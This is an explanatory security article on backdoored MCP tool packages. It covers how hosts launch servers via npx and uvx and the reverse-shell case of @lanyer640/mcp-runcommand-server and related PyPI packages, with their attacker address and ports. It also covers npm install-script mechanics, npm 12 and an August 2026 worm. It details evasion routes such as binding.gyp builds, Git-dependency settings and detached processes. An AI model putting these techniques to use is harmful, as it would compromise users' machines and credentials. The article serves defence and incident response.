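# Backdoored AI tool packages: install-time and runtime reverse shells, and how monitoring after installation detects them

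## How AI tool packages are installed and started, and what a reverse shell does

An AI tool package is software that gives an AI assistant an ability it lacks, such as reading files on a laptop, querying a database or sending email. Many of these packages follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from late 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. A backdoored package usually works as described, but it also lets an attacker run commands on the user's computer, often through a reverse shell, which is a command session that the user's own computer opens to the attacker.

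The protocol is widely used, and almost anyone can publish for it. Its maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software libraries for building MCP programs (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted more than 16,000 publicly available MCP servers by August 2025, the vast majority written by community developers. A developer can put a server on GitHub or on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, without anyone checking it first. A listing in the protocol's own registry adds little assurance, because publishers have to prove ownership of a code repository or a web domain, but the registry requires neither a code review nor a malware scan, according to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025).

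### Host, client and server

The host is the AI application that the user sees, such as the chat program Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. The server is a program that offers tools, which are functions the AI application can call. The client is a component inside the host that maintains the connection to one server. In the example in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, Visual Studio Code creates one client for a server from Sentry, an error-tracking service, and another for a server that handles files.

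The host handles all contact between the language model and the servers. It collects the descriptions of all available tools and passes them to the model. When the model outputs a tool call, the host's client sends it to the right server, and the host adds the result to the conversation.

The word "server" is slightly misleading here because it suggests a distant machine. A local MCP server is a process on the user's computer, and the host normally starts it. A remote server runs on its provider's machines, and the host reaches it over the web. In the example, the file server is local and Sentry's is remote. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security, relay a warning that people confuse the two and so misjudge what privileges a server has. Someone who thinks of adding a local server as connecting to a website may not realize that they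 are installing a program.

A malicious remote server runs on the attacker's own machines, so it can misuse any data the host sends but ordinarily cannot start a program on the user's laptop. Flaws in software on the user's side can make this possible. Errico and colleagues cite mcp-remote, a package with over 437,000 downloads, in which connecting to a malicious server could lead to remote code execution. A malicious local server needs no such flaw because the user has already agreed to run its code.

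### From a copied block to a running process

Hosts list their servers in a configuration file. Developers usually publish a ready-made entry next to their server's description, and the user copies it into the file. Model Context Protocol's *Connect to local MCP servers* demonstrates this with Claude Desktop and the file server. The entry contains a name for the server, a command (`npx`) and a list of arguments: the option `-y`, the name of the package and two folders that the server may use. When the user restarts Claude Desktop, it reads the entry and runs the command, much as if the user had typed it into a terminal. It does so again at every later launch.

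`npx`, which comes with npm's command-line software, fetches a package and runs it in one step. It first looks for the package in the local project. If the package is missing, `npx` installs it into a folder in npm's cache, makes that folder available to the new process and runs the command the package declares. `npx` normally asks before installing anything, partly to protect people who mistype a name, and the `-y` option answers "yes" in advance. Deleting `-y` from the entry would not bring the question back inside a host. According to npm's documentation, `npx` assumes "yes" whenever its input does not come from a terminal, and a host connects the server's input to itself.

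Python servers often use `uvx`, a similar command from the company Astral. It puts the tool in a temporary environment that Astral describes as disposable, and builds a new one if the user clears the cache. Zhao and colleagues class `npx` and `uvx` as non-persistent ways of setting up a server, in contrast to copying the source code, running `npm install` or using Docker. Only the package is non-persistent, so any changes its code made to the rest of the machine while running remain.

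The sources disagree slightly about which version runs. Zhao and colleagues list `-y` among the flags that make a host fetch the newest release at each launch, but according to npm's documentation the option only suppresses the confirmation prompt. The version depends on whether the entry names one and on the state of the cache. `uvx` takes the latest release on first use and then keeps to the cached copy. If an entry does not fix a version, a user can still, as Zhao and colleagues warn, read the source code, find it harmless, and some weeks later be running a different, malicious release.

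Some hosts add a server with one click, so the user doesn't have to copy anything. The proposal Model Context Protocol's *MCP client security requirements for local server* warned that such hosts could run a command without the user reviewing it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* now requires a host with one-click setup to show the exact command in full, mark it as potentially dangerous and wait for approval. This helps against attacks in which the entry contains an extra command after the legitimate one. It helps much less when the command is an ordinary `npx` followed by a plausible package name, because the harmful code is then inside the package.

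### Messages over standard input and output

Every process has three standard streams that carry text, one for input, one for output and one for errors and logging. A local server normally uses them to talk to the host. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client launches the server as a subprocess, writes requests to its input and reads replies from its output. Each message is one line of JSON-RPC, a format programs use to call functions in one another.

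In a typical exchange, the client may first send `server/discover` to learn which protocol versions and features the server supports. It then sends `tools/list`, and the server returns each tool's name, description and expected inputs. When the model calls a weather tool for San Francisco, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and the city, and the server returns a line of text. Sessions used to open with an `initialize` handshake, which the protocol version of July 28, 2026 removed. Clients that support both styles fall back to the handshake for older servers, so defenders may see either style in logs.

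To stop a server, the client closes the server's input, waits for it to exit, and kills it if it does not. If a server exits unexpectedly, the specification advises the client to restart it.

None of this restricts what else the server process does. It can open files and make its own network connections, and neither activity appears in its messages to the host. A backdoored server can also follow the protocol perfectly. In Zhao and colleagues' threat model, the attacker controls the server's code and documentation, follows the protocol and may even use the official libraries. The host's logs are therefore of limited help. Claude Desktop logs its connections to servers and any connection failures, plus whatever the server's author chooses to write to the error stream.

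### Four moments when the package's code runs

Third-party code can run at four moments in this sequence: installation or build, import, server start and tool call.

During installation, a package manager may run commands that the package declares for that purpose, which npm calls lifecycle scripts. It may also run code in order to build the package. All this happens before the server exists as a process. (Since version 12, which came out in 2026, npm no longer runs such scripts from dependencies by default, a change that GitHub set out in GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026).)

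At import, the server process loads its libraries, which runs their top-level code. A malicious library can therefore act at this point even if the server's author is honest. The server's own start-up code runs next. It reads settings and opens the channel to the client, and on a local machine it can do anything else as well. The user sees only an application opening, but the difference between import and start matters to a reviewer because import-time code may be in a library several levels down that nobody thought to read.

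In the workflow that Zhao and colleagues describe, the host launches a local server, and the server's start-up code runs before the host retrieves any tool descriptions. At that point, no model has received any information about the server, and the user has not typed anything.

A tool's code runs when the host passes on a call. The host and the model normally receive the tool's name and description but not its code, so a server may offer one malicious tool alongside several useful ones. Data sources and prompt templates, which a server can also offer, carry the same risk because requesting either one runs code on the server. A prompt template's code can run as soon as the user selects the template, without involving the model.

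Claude Desktop asks for the user's approval before each tool action. This is probably the safeguard users know best, but it covers only one of the four moments. Gaire and colleagues describe the host as the point that enforces policy, because it intercepts tool requests and can demand approval before forwarding them. A process that is starting up sends no tool request, so the host has nothing to intercept. The Model Context Protocol architecture specification also sets boundaries that keep a server from reading the whole conversation or looking into other servers, but these govern what the host sends to the server and do not confine the server's process on the machine.

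This also separates backdoored packages from the more familiar attacks on AI assistants. Errico and colleagues distinguish attackers who plant instructions in emails or support tickets, and so need the model to act on them, from supply-chain attackers, who distribute a compromised server and can execute code directly. Because start-up code runs without the model acting, a model that refuses every harmful request offers no protection against it.

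### What the process can reach

A local server runs with the permissions of the user's account. The Model Context Protocol guide warns that the server can perform any file operation the user could perform by hand. The host passes the two folders in the example entry to the server as arguments. A legitimate file server stays within those folders, but the operating system does not enforce the limit, so a malicious server can ignore it.

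The user's account typically has access to documents, source code and SSH keys, which let a developer log in to other machines. Configuration entries can also pass credentials to the server as environment variables, and the guide's example for a search service passes the access key this way. The process can normally open outgoing connections to the internet and to other machines on an office network.

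Isolation can limit all of this, depending on the kind. The temporary environments described in Astral's *Using tools* separate a tool's Python libraries from those of the user's project, but they don't keep the tool away from the user's files. A Docker container separates a program from the rest of the machine unless its launch options undo the separation. Zhao and colleagues give an example of an entry that mounts the computer's entire disk inside the container, which gives the server administrator-level access. The maintainers recommend that hosts run local servers in a sandbox with minimal access to files and the network, whereas they require the approval dialog for one-click setup.

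### The reverse shell

A shell is a program that reads commands, runs them and prints the results, such as the one a user types into in a terminal window. In normal remote administration, an administrator connects to a waiting machine and gets a shell on it. MITRE's *Reverse Shell*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, defines the reversed arrangement, in which the victim's machine connects to the attacker's waiting machine.

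To set up a reverse shell, the attacker runs a program that listens on a machine reachable from the internet. The code in the package opens an outgoing connection to that machine, starts a shell on the user's computer, and joins the shell's input and output to the connection. The shell then runs whatever the attacker types and sends back the results. MCP uses a similar arrangement, in which the host connects itself to a server's input and output.

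A reverse shell has the same permissions as the process that started it, so the attacker can act as the user without a password or another flaw to exploit. It is also more flexible than code that steals one particular file, because a person or program at the other end can look around before deciding what to do.

A reverse shell can get past a firewall because the connection starts from the user's machine. Home routers and office firewalls commonly block connections from outside that no machine inside requested, so they would usually stop an attacker from connecting to a port that malicious code had opened on the user's laptop. They restrict outgoing connections much less, because browsers, mail programs and software updates all depend on them. CyberDefenders' *Reverse Shell Attack* identifies this difference as the reason the technique works. Once a machine inside has opened a connection,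 data flows both ways over it, and the firewall lets the attacker's commands in as replies.

A rule can stop this only if it applies to outgoing traffic. Egress control limits which outside addresses a program may connect to. Blocking all outgoing traffic is seldom practical for MCP servers, because many of them exist to fetch something from the internet. A weather tool, for example, has to reach a weather service but has no obvious need to reach anything else.

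### Scanning before use and monitoring afterwards

Pre-deployment scanning means examining a package before anyone relies on it. People or programs read its code and trace what it could do, or they test-run it on an isolated machine that records its behaviour. The result holds for the version they examined and, in a test run, for the behaviour that the run triggered.

Post-install monitoring records and assesses what a package does on the machines where people have installed and use it, including which processes it starts, where it connects, and which files it changes. Elastic's detection rule *Potential Reverse Shell Activity via Terminal*, for example, checks the command lines of running processes for signs of a reverse shell and skips a list of known exceptions. Monitoring can catch code that arrived in a later update or stayed inactive during a test, but the code has usually started to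 run by the time monitoring raises an alert.

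## A documented case: the mcp-runcommand-server packages

The npm package `@lanyer640/mcp-runcommand-server` let an AI assistant run commands on the user's computer. From version 1.0.6, released in late September 2025, it also opened a reverse shell that let an attacker do the same. The main accounts are from two security companies, Koi (2025) and Checkmarx (*NPM Malware Alert*). Koi counted it as the second malicious MCP server in a week, after postmark-mcp, an email tool that secretly sent copies of its users' messages to an outsider.

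### From a clean release to version 1.0.6

The publisher released the package on September 6, 2025. It worked as described, with a `run_command` tool that executed a system command and returned the output to the AI application. Koi calls this original version completely legitimate and reports that the package collected hundreds of installs before the publisher added the malicious code a little over three weeks after the release.

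Checkmarx judges the early releases more harshly. Its researcher Bruno Dias found that version 1.0.5 had no built-in backdoor but passed the commands it received to a shell without any authentication or authorization, so any client that could connect to the server could run any command. Some of this risk is inherent in a tool built to run commands. On a laptop where the host is the only client, the realistic danger is that hostile text misleads the model into calling the tool. Checkmarx still recommends blocking every version, partly because of the missing authentication and authorization and partly because it distrusts the publisher.

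Checkmarx thinks the publisher inserted the shell deliberately and the account was not stolen. Account theft is a common way to get malicious code into a trusted package. Checkmarx cites the account's metadata and the order of events, in which the publisher released a harmless tool, let its use grow and then inserted the shell. The order of events is weak evidence by itself, since someone who stole the account in late September would have left the same trail. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the metadata, which Checkmarx does not describe in detail.

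Errico and colleagues call this pattern a rug pull and note that users commonly run the latest version of a server. Pinning the version to 1.0.5 in the configuration entry would have kept out the reverse shell, but not the weaknesses already in 1.0.5.

### Two shells to one address

Koi describes two independent reverse shells, both connecting to 45.115.38.27. The install-time shell starts from a `preinstall` script, which npm runs before installing the package, and connects to port 2333. The runtime shell is part of the server program, where it starts a hidden interactive shell and keeps its connection open for as long as the MCP server runs.

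According to Koi, the attacker included both shells to reach more victims. The install-time shell reaches people who install the package but never start it, such as a developer who only wants to evaluate it. The runtime shell reaches people whose settings block install scripts, because it opens when they use the server. npm 12 now blocks install scripts by default, which makes a runtime shell more useful to an attacker.

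Someone who installs the package with scripts allowed and then uses it triggers both reverse shells. This also gives the attacker another way to connect if the install-time connection drops. The `preinstall` script runs once per installation and doesn't reopen a dropped connection, but the runtime shell can connect again whenever the host launches the server.

A person could download the package's files and read them without running anything, so Koi slightly overstates the risk in concluding that it is nearly impossible to interact with the package without being compromised. That reader would have had a fair chance of noticing the problem, because the `preinstall` entry is in the package's description file and, according to Checkmarx, the attacker's address and port are hard-coded in the program. The working tool mainly fooled people who judged the package by trying it. It also made the backdoor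 somewhat harder to spot on a running machine, because a server that executes commands has an ordinary reason to start a shell. A connection to an unknown outside address is harder to explain, and a monitor could have recorded it.

### What opens the runtime shell

Koi and Checkmarx differ on what triggers the runtime shell. Koi reports that it opens when the user runs the MCP server. Checkmarx describes an altered `run_command` that calls `startServer()`, which then connects to the attacker's machine. If Checkmarx means the `run_command` tool, the shell would open only after the model called that tool, which might happen an hour after launch or never. Geordie AI's *Technical Advisory* (2025) also separates installation from runtime, but it attributes the remote shell only to "runtime scripts" and so does not resolve the difference.

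The advisories do not settle the question. Koi's account seems more likely, because `startServer()` is a natural name for code that runs at launch and an odd one for code that a tool calls each time it runs a command. Checkmarx may have used `run_command` loosely to mean the whole program. Three later Python packages use the same attacker address and open their shell at launch, but their code is separate, so they are weak evidence about this one. Checkmarx's alert also does not clearly describe two independent shells, and can be read as describing one shell that the `preinstall` script activates early.

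The trigger hardly matters on machines where the `preinstall` script ran, but it does matter to someone testing the package with install scripts turned off. If Koi is right, starting the server opens the suspicious connection. If Checkmarx's wording is literal, a tester who starts the server and lists its tools without calling one would see nothing wrong. When checking a possibly infected machine, it is safer to assume that starting version 1.0.6 or later was enough to open the connection.

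### When the malicious version appeared

Koi dates the malicious update to September 30, 2025. *Malicious code in @lanyer640/mcp-runcommand-server (npm)* (2025) shows an earlier time, 14:33 on September 29. It is Vulners' copy of a record from the public collection of malicious-package reports kept by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group.

The September 29 record probably came from an automated test run. OpenSSF's Package Analysis project runs packages that people upload to popular registries (Google, 2022). *Introducing Package Analysis* (Brown and Wheeler, 2022) describes how the project looks at which files a package accesses, which addresses it connects to and which commands it runs. The project's findings use stock phrases. According to OSV, a public database of vulnerable and malicious software, Package Analysis flagged a different npm package, `mcp-server-everything`,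 partly because it "communicates with a domain associated with malicious activity" (*MAL-2025-46986*, 2025). The September 29 record uses almost the same words.

The comparison entry's publication time matches the time of the automated finding to the second, and OpenSSF's collection imported the finding about 24 minutes later. If the record for `@lanyer640/mcp-runcommand-server` was created the same way, then by the afternoon of September 29 Package Analysis had run a version that contacted a suspicious address. Since Checkmarx found no hard-coded backdoor in 1.0.5, this was presumably version 1.0.6 or later.

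Time zones probably don't explain the difference. Assuming the record uses Coordinated Universal Time, 14:33 on September 29 was already September 30 only in places at least nine and a half hours ahead, such as eastern Australia. Koi may have used the date of a later malicious release, or the day its own system noticed the change. Koi also seems to have published its post on September 30, since it describes the post as coming five days after its September 25 analysis of postmark-mcp. The first malicious version was probably live by September 29, but this is an inference, because the copied record does not name the tool that produced it and none of the advisories gives npm's own upload time for 1.0.6.

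### Detection and removal

On this reading, an automated test run first detected the package, possibly within hours of the upload. Koi found the package while scanning software marketplaces with what it calls its risk engine. It does not explain which signals the engine used, so it is hard to tell from this case how well the method would work on other packages. On October 1, Dias identified the package and reported it to npm. Checkmarx shows the malicious code running in an isolated test environment but does not mention what first drew Dias's attention.

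npm then removed the package. Checkmarx describes the response as prompt and gives no exact date, so the removal happened on October 1 at the earliest. By October 3 Geordie AI was listing a GitHub advisory number for the package, GHSA-xmqc-rm22-fxq6. GitHub owns npm, so npm had probably acted by then. If the first malicious upload came on September 29, the backdoored versions were publicly available for roughly two to four days. Geordie AI also ties the package to a self-replicating attack campaign, but neither Koi nor Checkmarx describes any code that spreads itself, and this looks like a mistake.

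Removing the package from npm does not delete existing copies. Many organizations keep private stores of npm packages so that developers don't have to download them from the public registry each time, and Checkmarx warns that these stores may still supply the package. It advises blocking the package there, blocking connections to the attacker's address and searching old network logs for that address. Checkmarx highlights port 2333, but the search should cover every port because the related Python packages use port 4433.

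Checkmarx also recommends looking through projects' dependency lists and `node_modules` folders. This can miss the most likely kind of MCP server installation, because a host that launches a server with `npx` normally adds nothing to a project's dependency list. The traces are in the host's configuration file and npm's cache. Checkmarx published two scripts that search a disk for a folder with the package's name and compare the version inside with 1.0.6. With their default settings, they should also find a cached copy unless the user has cleared the cache.

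### The Python packages

In October researchers found three more MCP servers that opened a reverse shell to 45.115.38.27, this time on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. *3 Malicious MCP servers found on PyPI* (Korolevski, 2025), a post by a researcher at the security company JFrog, treats them as a continuation of the npm campaign. The strongest evidence for this is the shared address, but the packages also have nearly identical names and the same `run_command` tool. The table lists the indicators for all four packages.

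| Package | Registry | Versions with the shell | Port | Earliest dated finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `@lanyer640/mcp-runcommand-server` | npm | 1.0.6 and later | 2333 | September 29, 2025 |
| `mcp-runcommand-server` | PyPI | 1.0.5 and 1.0.7 to 1.0.13 | 4433 | October 10, 2025 |
| `mcp-runcommand-server2` | PyPI | 1.0.6 | 4433 | October 10, 2025 |
| `mcp-runcmd-server` | PyPI | 1.0 and 2.0 | 4433 | October 13, 2025 |

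The three Python packages contain the same payload. The program runs a command that opens the reverse shell before it starts the MCP server. Korolevski describes no code that runs during installation, so installing one of these packages without starting it was probably harmless, unlike installing the npm package. The command relies on the standard Unix shell, so it should work on Linux and macOS but not on an ordinary Windows machine.

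The publisher disclosed the connection in the README, which is written in Chinese. In Korolevski's translation, the server "supports executing system commands, and automatically connects to the specified IP:port during initialization". Korolevski suggests that this openness may have been an attempt to disguise the connection's purpose. The word "specified" might also have reassured readers, who could take it to mean an address the user chooses, but the address is fixed in the code. The README also doesn't mention that a shell is attached to the connection, so a user who read and accepted it would still not have agreed to give somebody else control of the machine.

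Korolevski's post appeared on October 19, after the packages had already been reported. OSV's *MAL-2025-191647* (2025), the database entry for `mcp-runcommand-server`, is dated October 10 and credits the researcher Kamil Mańkowski as its reporter. OSV's *MAL-2025-191648* (2025), for `mcp-runcommand-server2`, has a publication time less than a minute later, and OSV's *MAL-2025-191788* (2025), for `mcp-runcmd-server`, is dated October 13.

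The public warning came later than these dates suggest. The earliest import listed in any of the three entries was on December 2, more than seven weeks after Mańkowski's first finding, so an automatic check against this database in October or November would probably not have flagged any of the packages. The security company ReversingLabs initially listed six malicious versions of `mcp-runcommand-server`, and OSV shows that it added 1.0.5 and 1.0.8 only in March 2026, although Mańkowski's own list already included both. A rule that blocks the package by name also covers versions missing from such lists.

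### Downloads and victims

Korolevski puts the three Python packages' combined downloads at 1,600. This total is weak evidence of how many people ran them, because security systems also download packages. Package Analysis aims to run everything uploaded to the popular registries, and other companies operate their own scanners. Frequent releases can inflate the total, since each new version attracts another round of automatic downloads. The three packages had 11 versions between them, or about 145 downloads per version.

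Koi reports hundreds of installs of the npm package, but these happened while the package was still clean. Those users were exposed to the reverse shell only if they later received version 1.0.6 or above.

Estimating the number of victims from downloads requires an assumption about how many copies are in use. Security Boulevard's *Malicious MCP Server Found Quietly Stealing Emails* (2025) reports that Koi estimated about 300 organizations for postmark-mcp by assuming that perhaps 20% of its 1,500 weekly downloads were in use. Assuming 5% would have given 75. Nobody has published a measured rate for the mcp-runcommand-server packages, so applying Koi's 20% to them would be a guess.

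Download counts can also understate installations, because a company's private registry may download a package once and pass it to many developers. An installed copy opens a shell only if the computer can reach the attacker's address and the attacker's program is listening at that moment. None of the advisories identifies a victim or describes a command that the attacker typed. An organization would learn more about whether it was affected from its own records of outgoing connections to 45.115.38.27, provided that it kept them and that they cover laptops used outside the office.

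## Code that runs during installation

The install-time shell in `@lanyer640/mcp-runcommand-server` used a `preinstall` script in the package's description file, `package.json`, and did not exploit a flaw in npm. According to Robert (2026), npm ran these lifecycle scripts automatically for about sixteen years. npm 12 stopped doing so by default in July 2026, but many computers still have an older npm, and Python's installers have their own way of running a package author's code.

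### The steps of an npm installation

Installing one package usually installs many others. npm first resolves dependencies. It reads the list of packages that the requested package needs, picks a version of each that fits the stated range, and does the same for those packages' own dependencies. In a project, it records the chosen versions in a lockfile so that later installations use the same ones. It then downloads the packages and unpacks them, normally into a folder called `node_modules`.

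Until npm 12, npm ran a dependency's `preinstall`, `install` and `postinstall` scripts, in that order, after unpacking the package. Despite its name, `preinstall` runs after unpacking because it often starts a file inside the package. Many of these scripts are legitimate. Some, for example, build or download a native module, which is written in a language such as C++ and needs a separate build for each operating system and processor. According to Semgrep's *RIP post/preinstall scripts*, the scripts ran as shell commands with the full privileges of the user who ran `npm install`.

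The user saw little of this. According to npm's *Config*, the setting that shows the output of dependencies' scripts is off by default for ordinary installations, so in the terminal a script that built an image library looked much the same as one that connected to an attacker's machine.

A package could also run code without declaring a script. If a package had no install script of its own but contained a file called `binding.gyp`, which npm treats as a sign of a native module, npm automatically started the build tool `node-gyp`. Commands in that file can run while `node-gyp` prepares the build, so an attacker didn't need to include a real native module. Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, describes attacks with malware called Miasma that used a small `binding.gyp` in this way and got past scanners that checked only the declared `preinstall` and `postinstall`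 entries.

Some code could run even earlier, while npm was still fetching packages. A dependency can point to a Git repository instead of the registry, and npm then runs Git to fetch it. According to GitHub (2026), such a dependency could contain an npm settings file that made npm run another program instead of Git. This worked even with `--ignore-scripts`, which turns off lifecycle scripts.

### Dependencies of dependencies

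Every package in the dependency tree could run scripts during installation, including packages the user had never heard of. Suppose an honest developer publishes an MCP server that uses a web library, which uses a caching library. If an attacker takes over the caching library and adds a `preinstall` script, that script runs on the computers of people who install the server, even though the server's own code has not changed.

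Pinning the server's version doesn't reliably prevent this, because a server usually lists its dependencies as version ranges, and npm normally picks the newest version that fits when it installs the server afresh. In a project, the lockfile marks packages that declare install scripts with the entry `hasInstallScript`, as ApostropheCMS's *npm v12 and install scripts (allowScripts)* explains, so a reviewer can list those packages without running their scripts.

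### Processes that outlive the installer

npm waits for a script to exit, but not for every program that the script has started. A script can start another process, detach it and exit. npm then considers the script finished, the installation ends normally, and the operating system keeps the other process running under the user's account.

According to Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026), the payload of a worm that spread through npm in August 2026 started a detached copy of itself on developers' computers and then exited, so the copy could continue stealing data after the installation had ended. Unit 42 (2026), Palo Alto Networks' research group, observed that the installation finished without errors or warnings. On automated build servers, the worm stayed inside the job, and its messages went into the job's log, where defenders can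 search for them.

An install-time reverse shell can last until its process ends or the connection breaks. Uninstalling the package deletes its files but doesn't stop a process that is already running, so anyone who finds such a package also needs to check running processes and open connections.

### Python source packages and wheels

Python's common installers, pip and uv (the program behind `uvx`), have no equivalent of `postinstall`. Whether a package can run code during installation depends mostly on the format the author published it in.

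A wheel is a prebuilt package, essentially a zip archive of files that the installer copies into place. The installer also creates the command that starts the program. The wheel format has no way to specify a command to run at installation, so the author's code normally doesn't run until somebody imports the package or starts the program. However, a wheel can add a startup file that Python processes the next time it runs, before anyone imports the package.

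A source package contains the author's code and instructions for building it into a wheel, and the installer must run those instructions on the user's computer. In older packages, they are in `setup.py`, an ordinary Python program that can do anything the user can. Newer packages usually name a build tool in `pyproject.toml`, and the installer downloads that tool into a temporary environment and runs it. Like the environments that `uvx` creates, this environment doesn't restrict access to files or the network.

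Both installers normally use a wheel if one fits the user's Python version, operating system and processor, and build from source if none does. If a publisher uploads only a source package, the build code therefore runs for everyone who installs it with the usual settings.

The code can also run before installation. An installer sometimes has to run part of the build to learn what a source package depends on, so even `pip download` can execute the package's code. Downloading the archive through a browser and unpacking it for inspection avoids this.

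This also applies to dependencies, any of which may be available only as source. Users can refuse all source builds with `--only-binary :all:` in pip or `--no-build` in uv and `uvx`, but installation then fails if a wheel is missing. Refusing source builds would not have stopped the three Python packages that shared an attacker address with `@lanyer640/mcp-runcommand-server`, because they opened their shell at launch.

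### What npm 12 changed

According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), npm by default no longer runs dependencies' lifecycle scripts or implicit native builds, or fetches dependencies from Git or arbitrary web addresses, unless the user allows it.

npm 12 skips any script that nobody has approved, prints a warning and completes the installation. The `strict-allow-scripts` setting turns the warning into an error. Gooding notes that skipping a native build causes trouble only later, when a program tries to load the missing module. The packages that need approval include better-sqlite3, a common database driver. An MCP server that relies on it could install without an error and then crash, which gives its user a strong reason to approve whatever npm has blocked.

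The command `npm approve-scripts` approves packages by adding them to a list in the project's `package.json`. According to npm, each entry covers only the installed version by default, and an option extends it to all future versions. ApostropheCMS recommends the broader form for well-known build tools, because a version-specific approval lapses at the next update and the native build is then missing again. However, the broader form also lets an attacker who takes over one of those tools run code during installation again. For AI tool packages from little-known publishers, the version-specific form is the better choice.

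The approval step also depends on someone looking at the script. npm can list the command that each pending script runs, but Gooding reports that it doesn't show whether the script makes network connections or reads environment variables. In June, before the release, the vulnerability researcher Paul McCarty predicted that many developers would approve scripts blindly to get their software to build (Infosecurity Magazine, *GitHub to Update npm to Thwart Software Supply Chain Attacks*, 2026).

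The new rule applies only to dependencies. If someone copies an MCP server's source code from GitHub and runs `npm install` inside the folder, npm treats the server as the main project and still runs the server's own scripts.

pnpm, another package manager that uses the npm registry, blocked dependency scripts by default in version 10, about eighteen months before npm did. Version 11 added a minimum release age of 24 hours, so that pnpm by default passes over versions published within the last day. This addresses a problem that script blocking leaves open, since it also delays malicious updates that run their code later. A day may be too short, however. The backdoored versions of `@lanyer640/mcp-runcommand-server` were public for roughly two to four days, so the delay would have protected only people who installed the package on the first day. npm has a similar setting, `min-release-age`,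 but GitHub didn't include it among the defaults it changed in July.

### When a host launches a server through npx

When a host starts a server with `npx`, there is no project, so the approval list in `package.json` doesn't apply. According to npm, a separate setting, `allow-scripts`, covers `npx` and global installations and is empty by default. Install scripts from the server and its dependencies therefore shouldn't run under npm 12. Under earlier versions, they run during the launch that installs the package, but not during later launches from the same cached copy.

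The ApostropheCMS guide seems to contradict this, reporting that a command that installs better-sqlite3 in this one-off way "just works" with npm's defaults, although the package needs a native build. That passage probably describes npm 11, since the guide also states that readers' current Node.js still runs the scripts.

People can also turn scripts back on for one server. `npx` accepts npm's settings as options, and npm also reads settings from environment variables whose names begin with `npm_config_`. A ready-made configuration entry can contain both, so a reviewer should read its environment variables as well as its arguments. An entry with `--allow-scripts` needs an explanation, such as a database driver. `--dangerously-allow-all-scripts` is hardly ever justified in an MCP server entry.

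### Node.js releases that still run scripts

Most people get npm with Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, so their Node.js release usually determines the default. The table lists the npm version included in one release from each of the three Node.js lines that had long-term support in late 2026.

| Node.js release | Included npm | Runs dependency scripts by default |
|---|---|---|
| 22.18.0 | 10.9.3 | Yes |
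| 24.6.0 | 11.5.1 | Yes |
| 26.6.0 | 11.18.0 | Yes, and lists scripts that nobody has reviewed |

The current releases are newer, at 22.23.5, 24.23.0 and 26.14.0 according to Node.js. In a June planning issue (Node.js, 2026), the npm team asked for npm 12 to go into the 24 and 26 lines, where most users are, and marked both steps as tentative. The request did not cover the 22 line. Running `npm --version` shows which version a machine has, and versions below 12 run scripts by default. A computer can have several copies of Node.js, so the check has to use the copy that the host starts.

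npm's documentation is confusing on this point. For version 11.17.0, npm describes the approval list as advisory, with scripts still running. Another page from npm, filed under version 11, describes the scripts as blocked. The page is probably wrong about version 11, because the code change that JamieMagee (2026) contributed went into version 12 only. A warning in npm 11 also gives no protection on the first installation, since the scripts run anyway.

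Users can install npm 12 separately, without waiting for Node.js to include it. It works with Node.js 22 from version 22.22.2, Node.js 24 from 24.15.0, and Node.js 26 from 26.0.0.

### The keyv worm of August 2026

Four weeks after npm 12 came out, attackers began a campaign that relied on behaviour npm 12 had turned off. On August 4, 2026, somebody took over the GitHub account of Jared Wray, who maintains keyv, a data storage library that many other packages use. Datadog Security Labs dates the earliest malicious change it recovered to 09:02 UTC. At 09:08, someone used the same account to warn that unexpected code had appeared and that nobody should publish it. Version 6.0.0 of keyv appeared on npm at 09:35 with valid provenance, because the project's real release process had built it.

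The library still worked, but the attacker had added two files and a `preinstall` script that started one of them, a small loader. The loader downloaded Bun, an alternative to Node.js, from the official source if necessary, then used it to run a much larger program that collected passwords and access keys. If the program found a suitable npm publishing token, it added the same script to every package the token's owner could publish and released new versions. Brad LaPorte of the security company Morphisec, writing in SC Media, attributes the rapid spread to build servers, which install long chains of dependencies and often hold publishing tokens.

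The worm mainly stole credentials, but it also let its operators run commands. After sending stolen data, it executed any JavaScript in the reply. When Unit 42 sent dummy data to the operators' server, the reply was empty, so the researchers didn't learn what the operators might have run.

LaPorte reports more than 1,280 infected packages, but that is probably closer to a count of package versions. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of several hundred packages. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) counted over 1,300 versions. The security company Aikido counted 1,381 versions, but its package count was 444 in ITPro's *‘Shai-Hulud: Here We Go Again’* and at least 868 in The Hacker News' *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* (2026). Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes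 again* (2026) and Unit 42 both reported more than 400 packages. Another company, SafeDep, had the lowest count, verifying 353 malicious versions of 79 packages in the registry itself.

npm 12 would have stopped the `preinstall` script on machines with its default settings, as Chainguard's *The keyv and cacheable npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) points out. The attackers had left the library's own code alone, so the malicious files would have stayed unused on the disk unless something else started them. This follows from how the worm worked, and nobody has published infections broken down by npm version. The number of infected packages is a poor substitute because one stolen token can infect many: Chainguard lists 28 packages under the name `@ornikar` alone. Still, a month after the release, enough machines with publishing tokens were running install scripts to carry the worm into hundreds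 of packages.

The worm could also start without npm's scripts. It added settings to GitHub repositories that made the programming tools Visual Studio Code and Claude Code start the loader when a developer opened the project or began a session. Both tools first check whether the user trusts the folder. Unit 42 found that the Claude Code route failed in the version it analysed because a file was not in the expected place.

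Unit 42 found another route in the code but never saw it used. It targeted only the JavaScript client for the search software OpenSearch, adding an optional dependency on a Git repository instead of a script. A scanner looking for `preinstall` entries could have missed this, but npm 12 would have blocked the dependency by default.

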